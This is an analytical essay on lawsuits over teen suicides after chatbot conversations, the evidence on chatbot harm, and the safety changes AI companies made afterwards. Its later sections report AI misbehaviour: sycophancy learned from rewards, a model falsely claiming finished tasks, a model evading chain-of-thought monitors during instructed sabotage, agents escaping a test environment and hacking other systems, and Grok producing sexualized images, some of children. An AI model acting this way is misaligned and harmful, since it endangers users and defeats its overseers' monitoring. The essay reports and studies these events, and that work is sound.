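Registries are more likely to mislead. As many as 95 percent of American teenagers use social media, so nearly every depressed teenager will be a user anyway, just as nearly every delinquent in Fredric Wertham's day read comics. Investigators can use reports to decide where to look and to notice a new kind of harm, but not to work out how often a product causes a common illness.

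A lower threshold also risks turning a weak case into a permanent rule. Wertham argued for precaution in 1954, comparing children to plants and writing that a good gardener would "spray the whole field." Orben and Matias want governments to test remedies and keep checking them, which is safer. For instance, Meta could introduce its night block in some states a few months before others so researchers could compare teenagers' sleep. A few school districts could have run a similar test with crime comics in the 1950s.

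## The chatbot suicide lawsuits and what is known about harm to teenagers

Social media companies operated for well over a decade before American states won billions of dollars from them over harm to children. AI companies faced lawsuits over such harm much sooner. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both cases concern teenage boys who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and neither has produced a verdict.

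### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service that lets users talk to fictional characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was a 14-year-old in Florida who formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot based on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the relationship made her son withdraw from his family and that the service responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself. Shortly before his death, he asked the chatbot what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it asked him to do so.

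The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She also treated the chatbot as a product for the liability claims, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. She kept Google and Character.AI's two founders as defendants. Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, because a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's account is true.

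No jury decided it either. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, but did not immediately disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good reason to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

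### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself and offered to help him write a note. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyers also say that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit.

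OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." According to the company, Raine told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. The company also said Raine had written that he asked people around him for help and they ignored him (Insurance Journal, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had even blamed Raine for breaking its terms of use.

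In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, in which case the families can win by proving that it was defective, or a service, in which case they have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, and Conway's ruling in Florida doesn't bind a California judge.

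### Evidence from the chat logs

Chat logs are much better evidence than the McMartin interviews or anything Fredric Wertham had on comic books, because they record what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time. But the public has mostly seen excerpts that lawyers selected. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the company reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

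The Raines' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). The second number is hard to interpret because a message giving the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. A more useful figure is the 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems flagged for self-harm, which suggests that the company could have detected the danger while the conversations were going on. The Raines also say that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

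OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the death. ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline 100 times and still given dangerous help in other messages. Those messages could also have been dangerous without causing the death of someone who had been suicidal for years.

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* gives a skeptical reading of the Setzer logs. News reports often quoted one line in which the chatbot seemed to encourage him, but the same message also included "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" The article also argues that the chatbot may have taken "come home" literally, as part of the story. That reading is plausible and weakens the claim that the chatbot deliberately talked him into suicide, but it is a weaker defense of the product. Setzer had already told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts,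 and a service open to 14-year-olds should be able to stop role-playing when a user does that. Freethink concedes that the chatbot's failure to alert anyone could amount to negligence.

In the newer cases, the companies have had little chance to answer the allegations in court. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, says that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and introduced existential ideas unprompted. Mathias died in April 2026. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers and agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after Mathias's death. Law360 reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that a North Carolina couple has sued Google over Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop.

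### Surveys and tests

In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64 percent of American 13- to 17-year-olds said they used chatbots, and nearly a third used one daily. Only 9 percent used Character.AI. Common Sense Media had reported a few months earlier that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and that about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The gap between 9 and 72 percent suggests that many of Common Sense's respondents counted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions.

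Fewer teenagers ask chatbots about their mental health. Ambrose puts the share at one in eight adolescents. The figure seems to come from an early 2025 survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, led by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22 percent among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been below 13 percent among minors.

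McBain also led a test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. The researchers sent 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, and asked clinicians to rate how dangerous a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the safest questions and refused the most dangerous ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got worse results in 2025 when it sent ChatGPT prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful, but it wrote the prompts to find failures, so this is not the rate at which an ordinary teenager would get harmful responses.

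Single-question tests also miss how the Raine conversations developed. McBain said that exchanges that start out benign "can evolve in various directions" (Fortune, 2025). On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. This admission is among the strongest evidence against the company, because OpenAI had good reason not to exaggerate the problem.

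In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate has stayed the same, about 1.35 million people of all ages have such conversations each week.

The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT made any of these users suicidal. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 16 percent of American high school students said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service that most teenagers use will receive messages from some who have made such plans. But much depends on the quality of ChatGPT's replies. If it handled only 1 percent of the users in the estimate badly, that would still be about 13,500 people a week.

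### Experiments and long-term studies

Surveys and tests can't establish whether chatbots make teenagers more or less likely to harm themselves. To find out, researchers need to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use chatbots, preferably by assigning use at random, or at least follow the same teenagers for months or years.

The best-known experiments have been on adults. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. A Dartmouth team tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among people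 on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the Therabot conversations, and nobody does that for teenagers using ChatGPT alone.

The evidence on minors is thinner. In August 2026 Ambrose still described the effects of chatbots and AI companions as under-researched and asked Congress to pay for studies of children in particular. One bill before Congress would direct the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children's social development.

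### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

Some simple arithmetic shows why the lawsuits can't fill this gap. The CDC counted 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, a rate of 9.0 per 100,000, which implies a population of about 21.7 million. ChatGPT came out the following year, so it cannot have affected these figures. Suppose that 64 percent of this group now use chatbots, as in Pew's survey, that users are no more or less troubled than other teenagers, and that chatbots have no effect on suicide. The expected number of deaths among users each year is then:

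21,700,000 × 0.64 × 9.0 / 100,000 ≈ 1,250

That is about 24 a week. For Character.AI alone, which 9 percent of teenagers use, the figure is about 175 a year. These figures are rough, because the age groups in the two sources differ by a year and lonely teenagers may be more drawn to chatbots, but they are far larger than the number of lawsuits. Even if chatbots were harmless, some of the teenagers who die would have written to one about suicide, as others have written in diaries, and a few of their families would find the messages and call a lawyer.

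Suppose that using a chatbot raised a teenager's risk of suicide by 5 percent. About 60 more teenagers would die each year, but the increase would be hard to detect because chance alone can move the national total of 1,952 suicides by about 90 in either direction (roughly twice its square root). If chatbots instead lowered the risk by 5 percent, about 60 teenagers a year would survive. Their parents would have no reason to suspect that chatbots had made a difference, just as the patients in Sam Peltzman's argument never heard of the drug that could have helped them.

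A single case can still prove that a product is defective. The base rate explains why a suicidal teenager might have been talking to a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote back. If a car's brakes fail because of a badly designed valve, the design is defective even if that model has no more accidents than others. Similarly, a full transcript could show that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to a user whom OpenAI's software had flagged, and that OpenAI had a workable way to prevent it. The Raines would still have to prove that this contributed to their son's death, which depends on the facts of his life as well as on the chats. Either way, the case would not settle whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

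### Whether the alarm is a panic

By Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic, there is plenty of concern, and hostility is growing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, accusing it of calling harmful products safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Consensus is broad among politicians, and a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 to keep minors off AI companions. Outside Congress, however, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression, a free speech group, criticized Conway's ruling, and Ambrose opposes bans for minors.

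The alarm arrived quickly but has not faded in two years. In July 2026, lawyers told the California court that the cases could soon double to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

The word "panic" fits some claims about chatbots, but not the core complaint in the lawsuits. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, has heard friends and colleagues say that chatbots are causing a major decline in children's mental health. There is no good evidence for this, and the steep rise in depression among American girls between 2010 and 2021 came before ChatGPT. The lawsuits' core complaint is more modest. It is that companies offered teenagers chatbots that sometimes handled suicidal users badly. Published tests and OpenAI's admission about long conversations support this, though the courts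 have yet to rule on any particular death.

Freethink makes the fullest case that the chatbot lawsuits resemble earlier ones that blamed entertainment for suicides. Parents sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 over a song, Judas Priest in 1990 over supposed subliminal messages, the makers of the game *EverQuest* in 2002, and Netflix in 2021 over the series *13 Reasons Why*. These suits generally failed because the First Amendment protected the works and the families could not show that a song or a show had caused a suicide. Freethink adds that legislators are again acting on weak studies, and proposes that researchers decide in advance what findings would convince them that AI is or isn't a problem.

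That proposal is good, and it would have helped in the dispute over video games. But Freethink doesn't apply the same caution to its own claims. It states flatly that social media does not lead to poor mental health in young people, although the evidence is mixed.

Chatbots also differ from songs in ways that weaken the comparison. Osbourne recorded the same words for every listener and had no idea who was in distress. A chatbot responds to what a particular user has just disclosed, at any hour and for as long as the user continues, and the company can monitor the exchange. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that chatbots create an artificial closeness through human-like manners and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that is untrue or harmful. The group campaigns against such designs. A sycophantic chatbot could agree with a suicidal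 user that life is hopeless.

Ambrose tells legislators not to make sycophancy a scapegoat, partly because the word is hard to define in a law. Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that users want both affirming language and safe systems. The study could just as well support the opposite policy. If customers like a dangerous feature, a company that removes it loses business, so competition won't solve the problem. Ambrose's objection to the comparison with tobacco is more convincing. Every brand of cigarette contains the same harmful compounds, but chatbots differ widely, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest.

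### Why Ball thinks AI is unlike social media

Ball thinks treating AI as another kind of social media distorts more than it clarifies. Most people on social media scroll through content that a small number of others made and an algorithm selected. A chatbot user starts with an empty box and has to think of something to ask or make. Ball calls AI use "fundamentally creative" and the software purely reactive.

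This fits a teenager who is writing a program or a story much better than it fits one who spends the night talking to a Daenerys chatbot. "Purely reactive" is also too strong. A chatbot writes only after the user does, but it can then change the subject, ask questions or suggest a next step, which is what Habib alleges ChatGPT did with Mathias. Still, Ball is right that legislators can't simply apply findings about Instagram to ChatGPT, and that includes reassuring findings. Even if Instagram turned out to be harmless on average, parents would have learned little about companion chatbots.

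Ball associates the suicides and delusions particularly with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, and to a lesser extent with rival models of the same period. If that is right, the problem was a set of faulty products that companies could fix, and Ball argues that lawsuits had already pushed OpenAI to adopt age detection and parental controls. Mathias Habib died more than seven months after OpenAI began announcing such changes, so if his father's account is accurate, the fixes were incomplete.

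Ball thinks stricter rules could also backfire. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a website outside the United States, so a teenager whose parents block ChatGPT could move to such a site, with fewer safeguards and no monitoring. Similarly, Australian children used more messaging services and games after the social media ban. It is unknown how many teenagers would do this with chatbots, and a rule that protects most of them could be worthwhile even if some get around it.

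### Benefits to young users

Chatbots are available at any hour and cost little or nothing. Ambrose notes that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals, and that stigma and cost keep other people from getting care. Young people may also want to ask about sexuality or an illness without telling their parents. Ball thinks it is probably healthy for a child to talk through homework or a quarrel at school with a chatbot.

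In McBain's survey, about 93 percent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. In an earlier study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These students were adults, and people who dislike an app tend to stop using it before anyone surveys them. Users may also rate flattery as helpful. But these reports of benefit are about as strong as many of the reports of harm, which come from individual families after a death. Anyone who sees one kind of report as a serious reason for research should see the other the same way.

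Whether to ban chatbots for teenagers or make them safer depends partly on how much they help. A ban would do little harm if chatbots did nothing useful for unhappy teenagers. But if they comfort many and fail a few badly, better safeguards could save lives without removing that comfort.

### Adults and rogue agents in the same lawsuits

The lawsuits also concern adults. Families and users filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, six involving adults and one a teenager, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions even when they had no history of mental illness. An age check would not have protected the six adults, but general measures, such as testing chatbots in long conversations before release, could protect both adults and teenagers.

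The eight states' complaints emphasize promises to parents and harm to children, but they also cover bad medical and tax advice, and AI agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against a user's wishes. As evidence, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

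This is an early example of the alarm over children helping to bring a less visible risk before a court. The states are using laws against deceiving consumers, so they have to show that OpenAI misled the public, not that its agents could escape human control. A settlement could also drop the claims about agents and keep the ones about children, as Kefauver's bill lost its patent provision in 1962. But the attorneys general were able to include both subjects when they filed.

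## What AI companies changed after the lawsuits

The California cases against OpenAI could last for years, but the company began changing ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine family's suit. Some changes, such as parental controls, affect only teenagers, while others alter how the model responds to all users and overlap with alignment research. Since August 2025, OpenAI has published more safety tests covering both risks to young users and less visible risks, so work on child safety doesn't seem to have replaced other safety work. However, outsiders can't see how an AI company divides its staff and computing power, which would show whether child safety was drawing resources away from that other work.

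### OpenAI from August 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI began some of this work before the Raines sued on 26 August 2025. That spring it withdrew a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. A few weeks before the suit, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the suit. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis made it important to speak now. It promised parental controls and stronger protections for teenagers. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.

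OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off features such as voice and memory. If OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if they see signs of acute distress. The controls only help if the parents know about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts. The teenager can unlink the accounts later, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

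Age prediction could reach those teenagers. OpenAI announced it in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which ranked teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and had begun the rollout by mid-December. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the age the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the under-18 settings, which an adult can lift by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI gave no error rate. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, so the software that restricts teenagers would also let OpenAI relax its rules for adults.

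OpenAI also wrote rules of conduct for its models. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) requires extra care with under-18 users on subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) made the rules stricter. ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with teenagers altogether, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

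Adults got less new protection than children did. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support.

The most measurable change was OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. The share of acceptable responses rose from 51 to 98 percent on a new test of emotional reliance, and from 27 to 93 percent on a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It rose from 81 to 89 percent on an existing test of requests for self-harm instructions.

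The two largest gains partly reflect how OpenAI chose the test cases. It built the new tests around conversations its models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to do poorly. The 27 percent score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of ordinary conversations of this kind. To find out how much safer the update made ChatGPT, someone outside the company would need to test both versions on conversations OpenAI had not selected.

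### Character.AI, Meta and the others

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, it announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and that teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

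A bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that some children might harm themselves when the ban took away their chatbots, and asked California to issue a public service announcement, KQED reported in *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*. The prediction was reasonable for users with a strong emotional attachment, and the gradual reduction in hours was a sensible precaution.

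Meta's best-known change came from a leak of its internal chatbot rules, which Reuters obtained in August 2025. The rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children, Meta removed them and later called them an error. In a September letter, Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only because of the Reuters report.

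It is less clear what Google and Anthropic changed because of the lawsuits. Google settled the Garcia case alongside Character.AI and now faces a suit over Gemini. Anthropic already limited its Claude app to adults, so it had no teenage users to move to a restricted version. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball credited the lawsuits with OpenAI's new protections and was willing to bet that other companies would follow, but he didn't name any.

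### Why flattery is an alignment problem

A developer can't directly measure whether a chatbot is good for a distressed user, so it trains the model on something easier to measure. This can go wrong in four steps:

1. The developer scores the model's replies, partly by whether people like them.
2. Training makes replies with high scores more likely.
3. People often like agreement. In the *Science* study that Ambrose cited, they preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad.
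4. The model learns to agree with users in general, including those who would be safer if it disagreed.

At the end of this process, the model does what the score rewarded, which differs from what the developer wanted. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap in more capable systems, and it already appears in work unrelated to teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful tricks earn high rewards. The company's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. A coding agent that falsely reports success and a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager both score well without doing the job.

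OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 by rating the model's replies for sycophancy and using the ratings as a reward signal in training. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75 percent less common among paying users. This is ordinary alignment work, and it helps adults as much as children. But the rating is a proxy for what OpenAI wants, so a model could learn to avoid the flattery that the grader recognizes and still agree too readily in subtler ways. That problem gets harder as models become better than their graders at the task.

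### Why long conversations are dangerous

OpenAI's admission about long conversations concerns a different alignment problem, whether good behavior continues in unfamiliar situations. In the company's example, a model correctly recommends a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its training should have prevented. This may happen because developers train and test models mostly on shorter exchanges. Similarly, an AI agent might stay within its limits in a short test but exceed them after hours of setbacks.

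By 2026 OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users who react to each reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score is the share of the model's messages that follow its safety policies. This can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that 99 percent of messages are safe and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe message in a conversation with 100 replies is then:

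1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so fewer users would encounter one than if they were spread evenly, but those users would encounter several. The share of conversations with no unsafe messages would be more useful to parents.

Another remedy works outside the model's training. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which give ChatGPT notes on earlier signs of danger. They improved the rate of safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others. The same tool therefore helps with the danger in the Raine case and helps prevent violence. The summaries compensate for the model's weakness in long conversations but don't remove it.

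### Where the overlap ends

Age prediction determines which users get restrictions, but researchers learn nothing from it about a model's goals. If the software misjudged every user's age, the restrictions would apply to the wrong people and the underlying model would be unchanged. Parental controls and time limits are equally unrelated to alignment.

Rules against romantic role-play are closer to work on preventing loss of control, because OpenAI now trains its main model to follow them. But staff can tell whether a reply is romantic by reading it, whereas the worry with loss of control is that a model might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, or hide what it is doing.

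Better results on tests for under-18 users don't show that a model is easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of those tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI looks for misbehavior partly by scanning a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and this works less well if the model can control what it writes there. When researchers told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded 61 percent of the time in passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16 percent for Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. However, it broke fewer security and safety restrictions than Sol on most of OpenAI's other tests.

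In Meta's case, the developer's goal was the problem. The leaked document defined what staff and contractors should accept "when building and training" the chatbots, according to the Reuters report that Willison (2025) quotes. A chatbot that followed those rules could have flirted with a child, and better alignment techniques would only have made it follow them more reliably.

### Two system cards compared

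A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's risks and safety test results. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on 7 August 2025, 19 days before the Raines sued, and the Astra card 13 months later.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance and distress | Tests still in development | Tests with simulated long conversations |
| Users under 18 | Sexual content involving minors, in a general test of banned content | Six tests, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance |
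| Deception | Four tests, plus a check of real conversations | Coding and search tests, plus outside tests by Apollo Research |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning | A check for deception at launch; more tests added in April 2026 | A long section, including attempts to evade monitors |
| Biological weapons | Safeguards for high risk, as a precaution | The same, with three new tests for a higher level of risk |

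OpenAI added several tests of whether the model ignores restrictions to the alignment part of the card, which suggests that work on children had not displaced work on less visible risks. In one test, researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and left a shortcut in a system that was off limits. Sol attacked that system 55 percent of the time and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found that in simulations it sometimes attacked software suppliers that were outside its task.

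OpenAI's summary at the start of the Astra card doesn't suggest that child safety came to dominate the company's agenda either. It lists seven main points on safety, starting with hacking, and mentions teenagers only in the last sentence of the seventh.

This rules out only the crudest form of crowding out, because OpenAI might have added even more alignment tests without the lawsuits. It needed more anyway, since Astra is much more capable than GPT-5 and can do more damage. It designed the hacking test after the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, because a test can take one engineer a few days or a team months.

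The GPT-5 card also suggests that OpenAI had been giving psychological harm too little attention. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the model, and OpenAI listed their priorities as violent attacks, biological weapons and two ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Microsoft's testers did examine emotional dependence and crises, and found that GPT-5 had room to improve at recognizing distress. OpenAI called such situations important but apparently rare, although by its own later estimate more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the lawsuits then moved staff toward this problem, they may have corrected a distortion in the company's safety priorities.

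### Staff, money and delays

OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for its October 2025 update. Their involvement is unlikely to have reduced work on less visible risks, such as sabotage by models, because a psychiatrist who reviews conversations about suicide would not otherwise have been testing for it. The two kinds of work are more likely to compete for computing power and for the engineers who train the models.

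The clearest public evidence on resources comes from OpenAI's handling of its model Astra, which had nothing to do with children. After the Hugging Face incident and Astra's progress in hacking, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet its new security rules. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, then restricted its use for an initial period. When OpenAI released Astra, it began monitoring the model for misalignment whenever it uses tools for customers, at "significant compute cost." So a year after the Raines sued, OpenAI was still willing to spend money and delay work because of less visible risks. OpenAI did not mention delaying any release in its announcements about teenagers.

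Outsiders don't know how many people at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic work on teen safety and how many on alignment, or whether anyone moved from one to the other after August 2025. They also don't know which projects managers turned down, because AI companies don't publish lists of postponed work the way the US Consumer Product Safety Commission did after the 2008 toy law. Court cases might eventually provide some figures. Eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge about computing power for safety research, and they would probably need the company's internal records to prove it.

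### Can lawsuits push companies far enough?

Ball thinks this is how the American system should work. A lawsuit brings bad publicity, legal costs and the risk of a large award, so a prudent company fixes the problem before a court orders it to. The timing supports him on parental controls, which OpenAI introduced 34 days after the Raines sued. But lawsuits were one pressure among several, and the other changes fit his account less well. OpenAI was reducing sycophancy before the suit, Character.AI took a year to act, and Meta changed its rules because a reporter contacted the company.

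Ball also accepts that liability works best when the harm is tangible and usually physical. A family can sue over a death but not over a loss of control over AI that hasn't happened. If companies respond mainly to lawsuits, they have a reason to prioritize harms that already have victims, whether or not those harms are the most serious.

Leicht fears that companies will offer narrow fixes and leave the rest of the product unchanged. He compares a chatbot for minors to YouTube Kids, a separate product that sometimes showed children unsettling videos. He thinks companies give such products less attention than their main ones, and that parents do too because the label reassures them. OpenAI has so far avoided part of this problem by training its protections for teenagers into its main model. It also reduced sycophancy for all users.

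Leicht's criticism is more convincing about the decisions OpenAI left to itself. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage users of any age to depend on it, but the stricter rules against romantic language and claims to have feelings are for teenagers. The company decides how human ChatGPT should seem to a lonely young adult. It also writes most of the tests and can change its rules at any time. Leicht warns that companies can train a model to pass shallow tests without making it safe. OpenAI's tests are vulnerable to this because the company built many of them around failures it already knew about.

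Age-check laws for pornography rely on classifying a website's content, but a chatbot has no fixed content to classify. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by New York University researchers in Tech Policy Press, suggests that legislators could instead require companies to test their models, publish the results and show how they reduce foreseeable harms. The researchers concede that such rules are still vague and may be hard to enforce. But a requirement to test long conversations would cover 19-year-olds as well as 15-year-olds, and the same law could require tests for deception and sabotage.

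## AI-generated sexual images of children

OpenAI can dispute in court whether ChatGPT contributed to a death, but no AI company defends sexual images of children, which are illegal in the United States and Britain even when a model makes them. The open questions are how many AI-generated images there are and what legislators neglected while dealing with them.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

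Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025 it gained an image-editing feature. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 97.5 percent of the replies, the person instructing Grok had not written the original post. Some of the original posts came from teenage girls who had asked for something harmless, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Men then added sexual requests underneath, and Grok complied.

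Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok made 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. X limited the feature to paying users around 8 January. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that on 14 January X stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

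The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT's answers on self-harm. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 as sexualized, or 65 percent, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It judged that 101 of the images in the sample were sexualized images of children, and scaled up:

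4,600,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,200

The group published a figure of 23,338, calculated from a more exact total. Another random sample could easily have contained 80 or 120 such images, so by chance alone the estimate could range from about 19,000 to 28,000.

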